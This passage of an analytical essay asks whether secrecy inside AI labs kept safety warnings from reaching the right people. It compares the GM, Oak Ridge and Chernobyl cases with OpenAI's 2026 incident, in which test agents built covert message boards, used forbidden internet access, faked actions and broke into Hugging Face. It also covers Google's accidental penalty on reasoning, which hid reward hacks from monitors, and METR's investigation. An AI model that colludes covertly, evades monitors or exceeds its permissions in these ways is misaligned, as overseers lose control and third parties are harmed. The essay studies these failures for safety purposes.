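The GM case resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group holds part of the answer, but no rule at GM kept the parts separate. The company's own databases held information that would have helped to connect them, and people outside GM had made the connection by 2007. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that GM even had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who were supposed to notice when a problem in one system affected another.

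More information didn't make GM act quickly either. By 2011 staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be the cause, and outside lawyers had warned the company that it could face punitive damages. The investigation still dragged on, partly because the engineer who had changed the switch told investigators that he hadn't. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took the old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM then took another ten months to recall the cars.

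According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, Valukas described staff reluctant to write down safety concerns, and meetings where everyone nodded at a plan and then did nothing. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes his conclusion that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility".

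Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. GM paid for his investigation, however, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of writing what amounted to a corporate defense. It said he had left out material showing that GM's top management did regard stalling as a safety defect. If so, the delay had less to do with the engineers' ignorance about the airbags and more to do with the company's unwillingness to act.

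In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organizations unintentionally hide information from their own members, which she called "structural secrecy". People specialize, so they can't judge one another's evidence. Reports also get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and doubts get left out. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued that it was too cold to fly. Their managers overruled them, and the most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch didn't hear about the argument.

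Structural secrecy makes it harder to blame compartmentalization for a missed warning at an AI lab. Every large lab has specialists, summaries and layers of management, and would have them even if all its staff could read everything.

### When lifting the rule helped

After the colonel lifted the restriction at Oak Ridge, the engineers started to redesign the plant. They could because they were competent, they controlled the design, and the danger was to their own plant. At Chernobyl, the chief designer's notice went out but changed nothing. GM had no such restriction.

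Secrecy was dangerous at Oak Ridge because the people in danger didn't know there was anything to ask, so even a fast procedure for requesting information wouldn't have helped them. Segrè noticed the green water by chance when he came to correct their measurements. The Army could have volunteered the information, but its officers didn't understand the physics well enough to know that it mattered. The people who apply a need-to-know rule may be experts in security but not in the hazard.

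It was also nobody's job to tell them until Oppenheimer assigned the job to Feynman. He gave Feynman the names of the technically able people at Oak Ridge and told him to make sure they came to the meeting and really understood. The Soviet chief designer informed every RBMK plant, but apparently no one checked whether the operators had understood, or even heard. Shteynberg's commission found that no organization in the Soviet nuclear industry was fully responsible for a plant's safety, because each answered only for its own part of the work. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't notice that a warning is missing, but GM had much the same problem without secrecy.

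None of these cases is a close match for an AI lab.

| Case | Like an AI lab | Unlike an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Engineers handle something dangerous without knowing what another part of the project has learned about it | AI staff know what they are building and can read published research on its risks |
| RBMK reactors | Many systems share a flaw that their designers know about and their operators don't | The designers and operators belonged to separate state bodies, and more than two years passed between the discovery and the disaster |
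| Secret patents | The rules cover valuable techniques that rivals want | The orders kept inventions from other companies, not from colleagues, and also took away the right to a patent |
| GM ignition switch | A large company has many specialists, and costs compete with safety | The fault was in one simple part, and nobody was trying to steal it |

The Oak Ridge case is the best evidence that a secrecy rule can keep vital safety knowledge from people who would act on it, though the account rests largely on Feynman's memory. The GM case is probably the best guide to how a big company treats a warning that nobody is forbidden to share. An AI lab with compartments could have both problems, and removing the compartments would solve only the first.

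The AI case is also harder than any of the others because the safety knowledge may not exist yet. Los Alamos could calculate how much uranium was safe to keep in one place, so the engineers at Oak Ridge only needed to be given the answer. When a model starts to tamper with its own tests, perhaps no one in any compartment knows how dangerous that is. The researchers who saw it happen might need help from colleagues on several other projects to work out what to warn people about.

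## Warnings inside AI labs that did not reach the right people

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) using a message board that nobody had meant to provide. The team also saw internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. About six weeks later, agents used a second such board to organize their break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's security leaders had dealt with a related incident days before, without knowing that the agents were talking to one another.

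This is the best-documented case of a warning inside an AI lab failing to reach the right people. A training error at Google and a dispute over what OpenAI's board knew in 2022 and 2023 are also relevant, though there is less evidence about both. For each case, it matters who knew, who needed to know, and whether a secrecy rule or something else kept the information from reaching them.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

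The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on August 26, 2026.

| Date (2026) | What people learned | Who learned it | What they did |
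|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An internal team, which OpenAI doesn't name | Unknown; training and testing went on |
| June 27 | Suspicious scanning of the research network came from an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board | Incident responders and on-call staff | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
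| July 5 | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, which had crashed the day before | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of detection and response | Took the service offline and closed the known holes |
| July 6 | The leaders still didn't know about the board or what the agents' messages meant | – | Rebuilt the service and told its maker about a flaw; tests resumed on July 7 |
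| July 16–17 | An unknown attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19 | An ExploitGym run was behind unusual activity involving login credentials | Security staff | Began to investigate and to stop the runs |
| July 20 | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Security staff at both companies | Shut the test down; OpenAI went public on July 21 |

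The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, about 46 days after OpenAI employees noticed something wrong in late May, 14 days after the June alert, and 5 days after the leaders rebuilt the service. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover tests like this one, and says the expanded system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

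OpenAI didn't recognize its part in the attack until it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the information, much like the groups in the hidden-profile experiments, and they worked out what had happened within a day of sharing it.

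OpenAI accepts more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. In the report, it says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it says they "should have". It also admits in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

The claim that the leaders didn't know calls for some caution. According to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had already asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and a company in that position is better off if its leaders didn't know. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", but he was responsible for the response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) couldn't settle the question either, because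 both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside its scope.

### Who could have used the warnings

In May, the researchers training OpenAI's new models probably had the greatest need to know about the message board. One of those models, an internal research prototype that later drove most of the attack, was still in training while agents had access to the board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings and for using improvised ways to communicate.

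A researcher who heard about the board in May could have closed it before the model learned to look for one. By July, the model had already learned to do so. The security team accidentally wiped the board when rebuilding the crashed service, but agents set up a new one on July 8, a day after the tests resumed.

On July 5 and 6, the security leaders needed the same information to decide whether to restart the tests. They treated the incident as a break-in through a software flaw, so they fixed it, withdrew the credentials and told the software's maker. This made sense if the flaw was the whole problem, but fixing one flaw does much less good if hundreds of agents can tell one another about every flaw they find. In that case, the leaders would have had a reason to ask what the agents would try next.

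The leaders might not have kept the tests off even if they had known what the on-call staff knew in June. The staff knew about the board and the intrusion into the network, and they let the run continue. On July 20, when the leaders understood what had happened, they blocked ExploitGym completely and cut research work off from the service the agents had used, but by then they knew the agents had attacked another company.

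There is a stronger case that the May warning mattered, because it would have been easy to act on. The lab only had to stop agents in training from leaving files where other agents could read them, which would not have required canceling a test or delaying a model. Even so, the model had learned other ways to cheat and might have found another way to pass information between agents.

### Did a compartment stand in the way?

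OpenAI doesn't blame compartmentalization in either document, and WIRED doesn't mention it as a cause. WIRED reports that it is unclear why the employees who knew about the board apparently didn't tell Stuckey and other executives. When its reporters asked, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

The main reason to suspect a secrecy rule is that only a few OpenAI staff used the model behind most of the attack. If the team that saw the board in May was working on a restricted project, its members may have thought they weren't allowed to tell colleagues outside the project about the problem. Someone on another project who would have recognized the danger may also have had no access to the logs. But OpenAI hasn't said which team it was or whether the model was restricted at the time. A prototype the company never meant to release might have had few users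 simply because few people needed it.

Events in June and July are harder to explain this way. The responders who traced the June alert to the message board did the same kind of work as the leaders who still hadn't heard of it eight or nine days later. It would be very strange for a rule to let on-call staff investigate a run but forbid them to tell the heads of incident response. The responders also had enough access to find both the test and the board, so compartmentalization didn't prevent the discovery.

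OpenAI's planned remedies also suggest a different cause. The company promises to define which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. None of these changes gives more people access to restricted projects. If OpenAI had found a secrecy rule at fault, it would presumably have changed the rule, though it might not have said so in public.

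After the incident, OpenAI restricted its own researchers' access to the model. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote the company's statement that it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. One suspects that OpenAI was protecting research secrets, and another sees no good reason to keep the company's own researchers away permanently. Security is a plausible reason, since the model had just broken into two companies' systems, one of them OpenAI's. But researchers can no longer run new experiments to learn why the model behaved as it did, so they must rely on records of its actions. This is the clearest conflict between security and safety research in the case, but it arose only after the warnings had failed.

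### Nobody's kind of incident

OpenAI attributes its response mainly to unclear categories and unclear responsibility. It says that AI agents' behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing it can take expertise from several specialist teams.

The message board is a good example. A researcher who trains models might see a model finding an odd way to get its task done, and would want to know whether training had rewarded the behavior. A security engineer might see careless file permissions on an internal service and want to know what else the agents could reach. Only someone who asked both questions would realize that OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents to get around the company's security.

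OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding a procedure for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's makers intended. The company says the procedure will "clarify decision rights" for pausing work and isolating systems, which suggests that the on-call staff in June may not have known whether they had the authority to stop the run. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis.

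Unclear categories explain the gap between the June responders and their leaders better than secrecy does. GM's engineers also classified a dangerous fault as a convenience problem, and it stayed in that category for years. But unclear categories don't fully excuse what happened in May. OpenAI had forbidden the internet access that the team observed, so the team didn't need a new category to see that something had broken a rule.

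### Signs that looked like ordinary cheating

AI labs often see their models cheat by reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to earn a high score, such as looking up the answer. OpenAI says it has seen reward hacks for a decade and that most are simple shortcuts. The first message on the board, on May 12, was a request for a file that an agent needed for its task and couldn't get. A researcher who deals with reward hacks every week could easily mistake such a message for another one.

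ExploitGym made the signs even easier to dismiss because it tests whether models can hack, and a security tool will raise alarms when they try. When the responders traced the June alert to a hacking test, they had a true and apparently harmless explanation, and they may have stopped there. Stuckey's comment that the "investigative thesis of that day" was wildly different from what OpenAI knows now fits this account.

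This explanation best accounts for the people who knew about the board and did nothing, because employees don't escalate what they consider normal. It also implies that a meeting of all the right people might have failed, if everyone there had seen so many reward hacks that one more didn't worry them.

Some of the relevant knowledge didn't exist on July 6, so nobody could have passed it to OpenAI's leaders. The more serious forms of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model, but the company didn't measure this trend until it went back through its records after the attack. Before the incident, it had monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models in the tests where the attack began.

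Stuckey's remark is the only public description of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking at the time. Without interviews or internal messages, the explanation is based on how the signs would have looked to a reasonable person and on OpenAI's claim that such cheating was common.

### Were people too busy, or unwilling to stop?

There is little direct evidence about workload. June 27 was a Saturday, and the service crashed on Saturday, July 4, a national holiday, so few experienced people may have been on duty. WIRED notes that OpenAI doesn't explain why the alert about the crash came only the next day. But weekend staffing can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI started shutting down runs on July 19, which was a Sunday.

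There are clearer signs of an incentive to keep going. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after it discovered that something had taken control of an internal service. California's attorney general accuses the company of ignoring obvious signs and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A public interest law group makes a similar accusation in its own lawsuit (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Neither suit has been decided. OpenAI says the state's suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

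If the lawsuits are right, the company knew enough and carried on, so better communication would have made little difference. That would challenge any explanation in which warnings were lost through secrecy or confusion. But "the company knew" may mean that several employees each knew part of the problem and never told each other, as happened at GM. A court may treat the company as one party, but whether compartmentalization was to blame depends on which employees knew.

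One of OpenAI's new rules would help with both overwork and reluctance. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would make pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The rule would apply only if someone classed the alert as severe.

More monitoring will also produce more alerts. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* imagines an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and reads only summaries written by other models. Those models may describe another agent's behavior too favorably, as the outside investigators observed in some of the AI systems that helped them read transcripts. The right person could then receive a warning on time and still not act on it because the summary made it sound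 routine.

### Is ordinary failure enough to explain it?

There is a strong case that ordinary organizational failure caused the incident. Staff saw the signs but classed them as routine, had no clear duty to pass them on, and worked at a company that wanted its tests to continue. These causes, which all appear in other industries, are enough to explain the whole sequence without any secrecy rule. They also explain the June decision, which people made knowing the key fact. A lab that removed its compartments but changed nothing else could have the same incident again.

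Compartmentalization may still cause some of these ordinary failures. Employees who have to check before discussing their work may get out of the habit of mentioning things that look odd, and may never learn who would want to know. An investigator would then find no rule that blocked a warning, because nobody tried to send one, and the failure would look like poor escalation. This hypothesis is reasonable, and a lab could test it by comparing how often staff report odd behavior on open and restricted projects, but no lab has published such a comparison.

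How much OpenAI's silence about compartments should count as evidence depends on how likely the company was to admit that they contributed to the incident. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that they did. If there was an 80 percent chance that OpenAI would have said so, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to 8 percent (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)). If there was only a 25 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to 24 percent. A company has security and legal reasons not to describe its internal secrecy, so the smaller drop is probably closer to what the silence alone justifies.

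Compartmentalization seems very unlikely to have caused the failures of June and July, because the responders and their leaders worked in the same function, and the people who found the board didn't think it was worth stopping a test for. It may have played a part in May, when a still-unidentified team saw the problem first.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. This works only while training gives the model no incentive to hide them. If training punishes the model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating and stop writing about it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* says the worst combination is to penalize reward hacks but reward finished tasks, because the model's best strategy is then to cheat without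 being obvious.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning, which Google says it doesn't do. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released.

During the run, features of the model's answers associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61 percent less common. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2 percent of all its hacks at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

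If hacks increased in line with the features associated with them, which is only an assumption, the change for every 100 hacks at the start would look like this:

| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it kept quiet about | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted only the hacks the model admitted to would record a fall of about 10 percent, even though the actual number of hacks rose by a quarter. A monitor that searched for words about hacking would give an even more reassuring result. So an engineer who didn't know about the penalty could have concluded from the monitoring data that training was making the model more honest.

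To check the cause, Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the later run. This is good evidence that the penalty led to the drop in these mentions, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

The people who set up training runs needed to know that penalizing written reasoning is dangerous and that their own run was doing it. Researchers had discussed the danger publicly, and whether the run penalized reasoning depended on how it was configured. The published figures describe what the model did, not who set up the run or how long it took anyone to notice, so they don't show that compartmentalization kept a warning from anyone. A mistake in the setup is a simpler explanation than compartmentalization.

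Secrecy could still matter after such a discovery. Every team that trains a reasoning model should check for the same error, but describing it exactly might reveal how the lab scores its models, which is an algorithmic insight. Google's published account gives the effect in four numbers and leaves out most of the design, but it gives another team enough information to know what to look for.

Some hazards go unnoticed because nobody has built a test for them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning showed. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. Even perfect communication between Google's teams wouldn't have helped, since no team had this information to share.

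### What OpenAI's board did not hear

A chief executive can keep safety knowledge from a board even without compartmentalization. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The last claim matters most for safety, because a board can't judge whether safety checks work if it is wrong about which ones exist.

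Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's brief dismissal and return, rejected her criticism. He said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers also pointed out that ChatGPT was built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

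Their second point is a fair answer to the complaint about ChatGPT, since the release revealed little new about the model. The first doesn't answer Toner's claim about safety processes, because why the directors dismissed Altman is a separate question from whether he had told them the truth. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and Taylor led the board that kept him.

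If Toner is right, this was withholding rather than compartmentalization. A board oversees the chief executive and needs to know how the company checks its models, so any sensible need-to-know rule would have included the directors. Loosening the rules for engineers would have helped the directors only if an engineer had felt free to go to them directly. Compartmentalization could still make withholding easier, because fewer employees would know enough to notice that the board was misinformed.

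### What the public record leaves out

The table lists the failures separately, because the causes in the Hugging Face case seem to have changed between May and July.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Did a secrecy rule contribute? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May 2026: a team saw the message board, but security leaders didn't hear of it | Staff took it for ordinary cheating, or didn't know whom to tell | Possibly; the team and its access rules are unknown | Weak on the cause; good on the fact that the team knew |
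| OpenAI, June 27: on-call staff let the run continue | Misjudgment, and perhaps unclear authority to stop it | Very unlikely; they had the key fact | Fairly good, but all from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 5–6: leaders restarted tests without knowing about the board | Poor escalation within incident response | Unlikely | Fairly good, but OpenAI gains from saying that they didn't know |
| Google: a penalty reached a model's written reasoning | An error in setting up the run | No sign of it | Good on the effect; weak on who knew |
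| OpenAI's board, 2022–2023 | Withholding by the chief executive, if Toner is right | No | Disputed testimony |

None of these cases clearly shows a secrecy rule keeping a warning from someone who would have acted on it. But the public cases aren't a fair sample. The Hugging Face incident became public because it had a victim, which announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Smalley reports California's allegations that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The public can therefore examine only a few of these incidents closely.

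Failures caused by secrecy are probably the least likely to become public. The few people who know about them have signed agreements not to talk, and colleagues outside the compartment can't notice that a warning is missing. Suppose secrecy and ordinary neglect each caused 20 failures at the labs, and 5 percent of the failures from secrecy became public, compared with 25 percent of those from neglect. The public would hear of one failure due to secrecy and five due to neglect, and might conclude that secrecy hardly mattered.

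The same figures are also consistent with secrecy having caused only one or two failures, so the gap in the record isn't evidence that hidden cases exist. To find out whether they do, someone with access to several compartments would need to check whether a hazard that one team had recorded later surprised another.

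## Sharing safety findings with outside evaluators, other labs and governments

Few people inside a lab can compare what staff in its different compartments know, and none can compare it with what other labs know, but outsiders sometimes can. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause disasters, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and nonpublic information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or faking results. Each company might have known about its own cases, but only someone with access to several companies could see how common the problem was. METR wrote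 a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the nonpublic evidence that METR wanted to publish.

Other labs need safety knowledge because their models may develop the same faults. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so a warning from OpenAI in May could have helped those companies know what to look for. The owner of a system that an agent is attacking needs to know within hours. Governments need to know about dangerous capabilities early enough to protect hospitals, power grids and their own networks, and only governments can force a company to stop.

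### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks labs will be least willing to involve outsiders when they most need them. His 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least equals the best humans at every cognitive task. He argues in four steps:

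1. Labs already wait about three to nine months before they announce a new capability, by his guess. A lab with AGI will want to wait longer, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. It will find this easier than past secret projects did, because AGI can do much of the research and fewer people need to know.
2. The few dozen people who check whether the system is trustworthy, and the similarly small group of executives and government officials who weigh their concerns, will consult few outside experts, because each one might leak.
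3. Some faults in a system's goals will lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once the system is more capable than its makers and has broad permissions, even one such fault could be catastrophic. Hurried and largely automated development will probably produce several.
4. The most likely result is a system that the small group trusts but shouldn't.

He adds that if the group does succeed in making the system obey, its members will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

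Besides a published safety argument and access for ten thousand researchers, Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret. He also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass some threshold, and to let employees criticize the safety argument in public without asking permission. He expects this to bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a wider range of critics.

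Having more outside researchers test a model would help most with faults that show up in its behavior. Researchers who can only send a model questions can't examine its training records, which might show why it learned to cheat. And if a model has learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test, even a large number of testers might see only good behavior.

The main objection to Kokotajlo's position is that openness also helps thieves and rivals. He used to agree, because he thought that announcing progress toward AGI would intensify the race and that the least careful competitor would win. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what American labs are doing even if the labs are secretive. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

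This example is weaker evidence about other kinds of rival. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, but a competing American company probably wouldn't learn as much about another lab. A published score could show that company that an approach works and help it raise the money to copy the approach. Giving ten thousand people access would also lead to leaks. If each person had the same 1 in 200 chance of leaking per year used earlier for employees, about 50 of them would leak each year.

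Kokotajlo's proposal limits what people given access could leak. Companies would closely monitor that access and keep the model weights to themselves, so most leaks would reveal what a model can do rather than how to build one. But rivals could use the model's answers to train their own, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, so the monitoring would have to detect that too.

Much of this disagreement is about how well secrecy works. If a capable state will steal the secrets anyway, hiding a model mainly keeps it from people who could help make it safe. A lab that had reached ISL5 might keep most rivals out, and would lose more by publishing.

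### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident while its own investigation continued. On July 29, 2026, it reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

They had planned to stay for only two. On that first visit they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they questioned in their first draft how OpenAI had selected these transcripts, the company invited them back on August 5 and 6. They pointed out in their second draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again on August 15 and 16. This time it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They already had some of these.

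The later visits corrected at least one serious misunderstanding. Wijk and colleagues had thought that the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage in one of their projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. If OpenAI had stuck to the original two days, Wijk and colleagues' report might have missed one of the main organizers.

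The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had encouraged the behavior. OpenAI also chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13.

The agreement excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had handled its own investigation. An outsider would need to ask these questions to find out whether a warning had failed to reach someone. The outside investigators could therefore learn very little about how OpenAI's staff communicated, although they could learn a great deal about the agents.

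The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and several said that the models had tended to make improvised message boards since at least May. So several researchers knew about the tendency by August, but the interviews don't establish whether they knew in May or learned of it after the attack.

The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what outside investigators would need. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that proposal with what the team got.

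| What METR said a thorough investigation would need | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not the research model behind the other 95 percent |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to 13 |
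| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behavior were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from the published report. The two sides then looked for wording to tell readers where something was missing. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

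The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let the team publish only 30, so it paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. After OpenAI made other comments on the draft, the team changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

Readers of most sanitized summaries have to rely on the secret's owner not to leave out anything important. Here, three outsiders who had seen more of the original material vouched for the public version without revealing what OpenAI had removed. This gave readers some assurance while protecting trade secrets.

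How much assurance the report provides depends on how independent the three were. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyze the data.

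Critics concluded that the investigation should not be called independent. They said OpenAI chose the questions, could delete what it liked and could decline to invite METR next time, yet still got the good publicity of an outside review. They also objected that three people and six days were far too little to investigate an attack by hundreds of agents, and that the team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, for much of its analysis.

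Wijk and colleagues defend their approach in the same footnote. They want to reduce the disincentives for companies to share information about such incidents voluntarily, they found OpenAI very forthcoming with answers and additional data, and they stand by their substantive conclusions. Without this approach, there would probably have been no outside investigation, since OpenAI didn't have to give outsiders access. The team was also frank about the investigation's limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said beforehand that this would not be a full root-cause investigation.

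Because of the footnote, readers have reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. Pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI would lead the authors to soften their criticism, which makes their damaging findings more credible, such as the finding that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions the agents had faked. The report's praise for OpenAI and what it leaves out deserve more caution.

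Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, blame the lack of a public investigator. They say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts, and as far as they know, everyone who has examined them needed OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Such a body wouldn't depend on companies to invite it back, but it would need access to the same secrets and would have to protect them.

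METR's position has improved since its first work with labs. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It did that early work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood have since spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new ones. METR published that work in October 2026.

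### METR's own compartments

Outside evaluators also compartmentalize. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Information about unreleased models is at the most restricted end, including which company made them and when METR will test them. Only researchers evaluating a particular model can see its answers, and METR makes a secret copy of its software for each evaluation.

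METR staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They call its maker the "playful-panda lab". New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry shown on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a prediction market. Even saying that METR has no access to a certain model can help people work out by elimination which models it does have.

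METR has good reason to be careful. Companies wouldn't share their models with an organization that leaked, and attackers have already targeted METR. During 2026 they stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Still, each outside organization that receives a lab's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them from.

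These rules could recreate the problem that outside evaluation is meant to solve. Suppose one METR researcher sees a strange behavior in playful-panda, and a colleague sees it in another company's model. Unless someone has access to both evaluations, neither may realize that two labs have the same problem. Even if they find out, METR may need permission from one company before it can warn the other. The Frontier Risk Report is evidence that METR can get such permission, but that was a planned project with four willing companies.

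### The dismissals of October 2026

About a month after METR's report came out, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. It also dismissed Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. The two sides disagree about why.

OpenAI said on October 1 that its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told CBS News it had found a pattern of misconduct. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation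 group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The researchers each describe a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, a task that requires talking to outsiders.
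- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's e-mail. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't.

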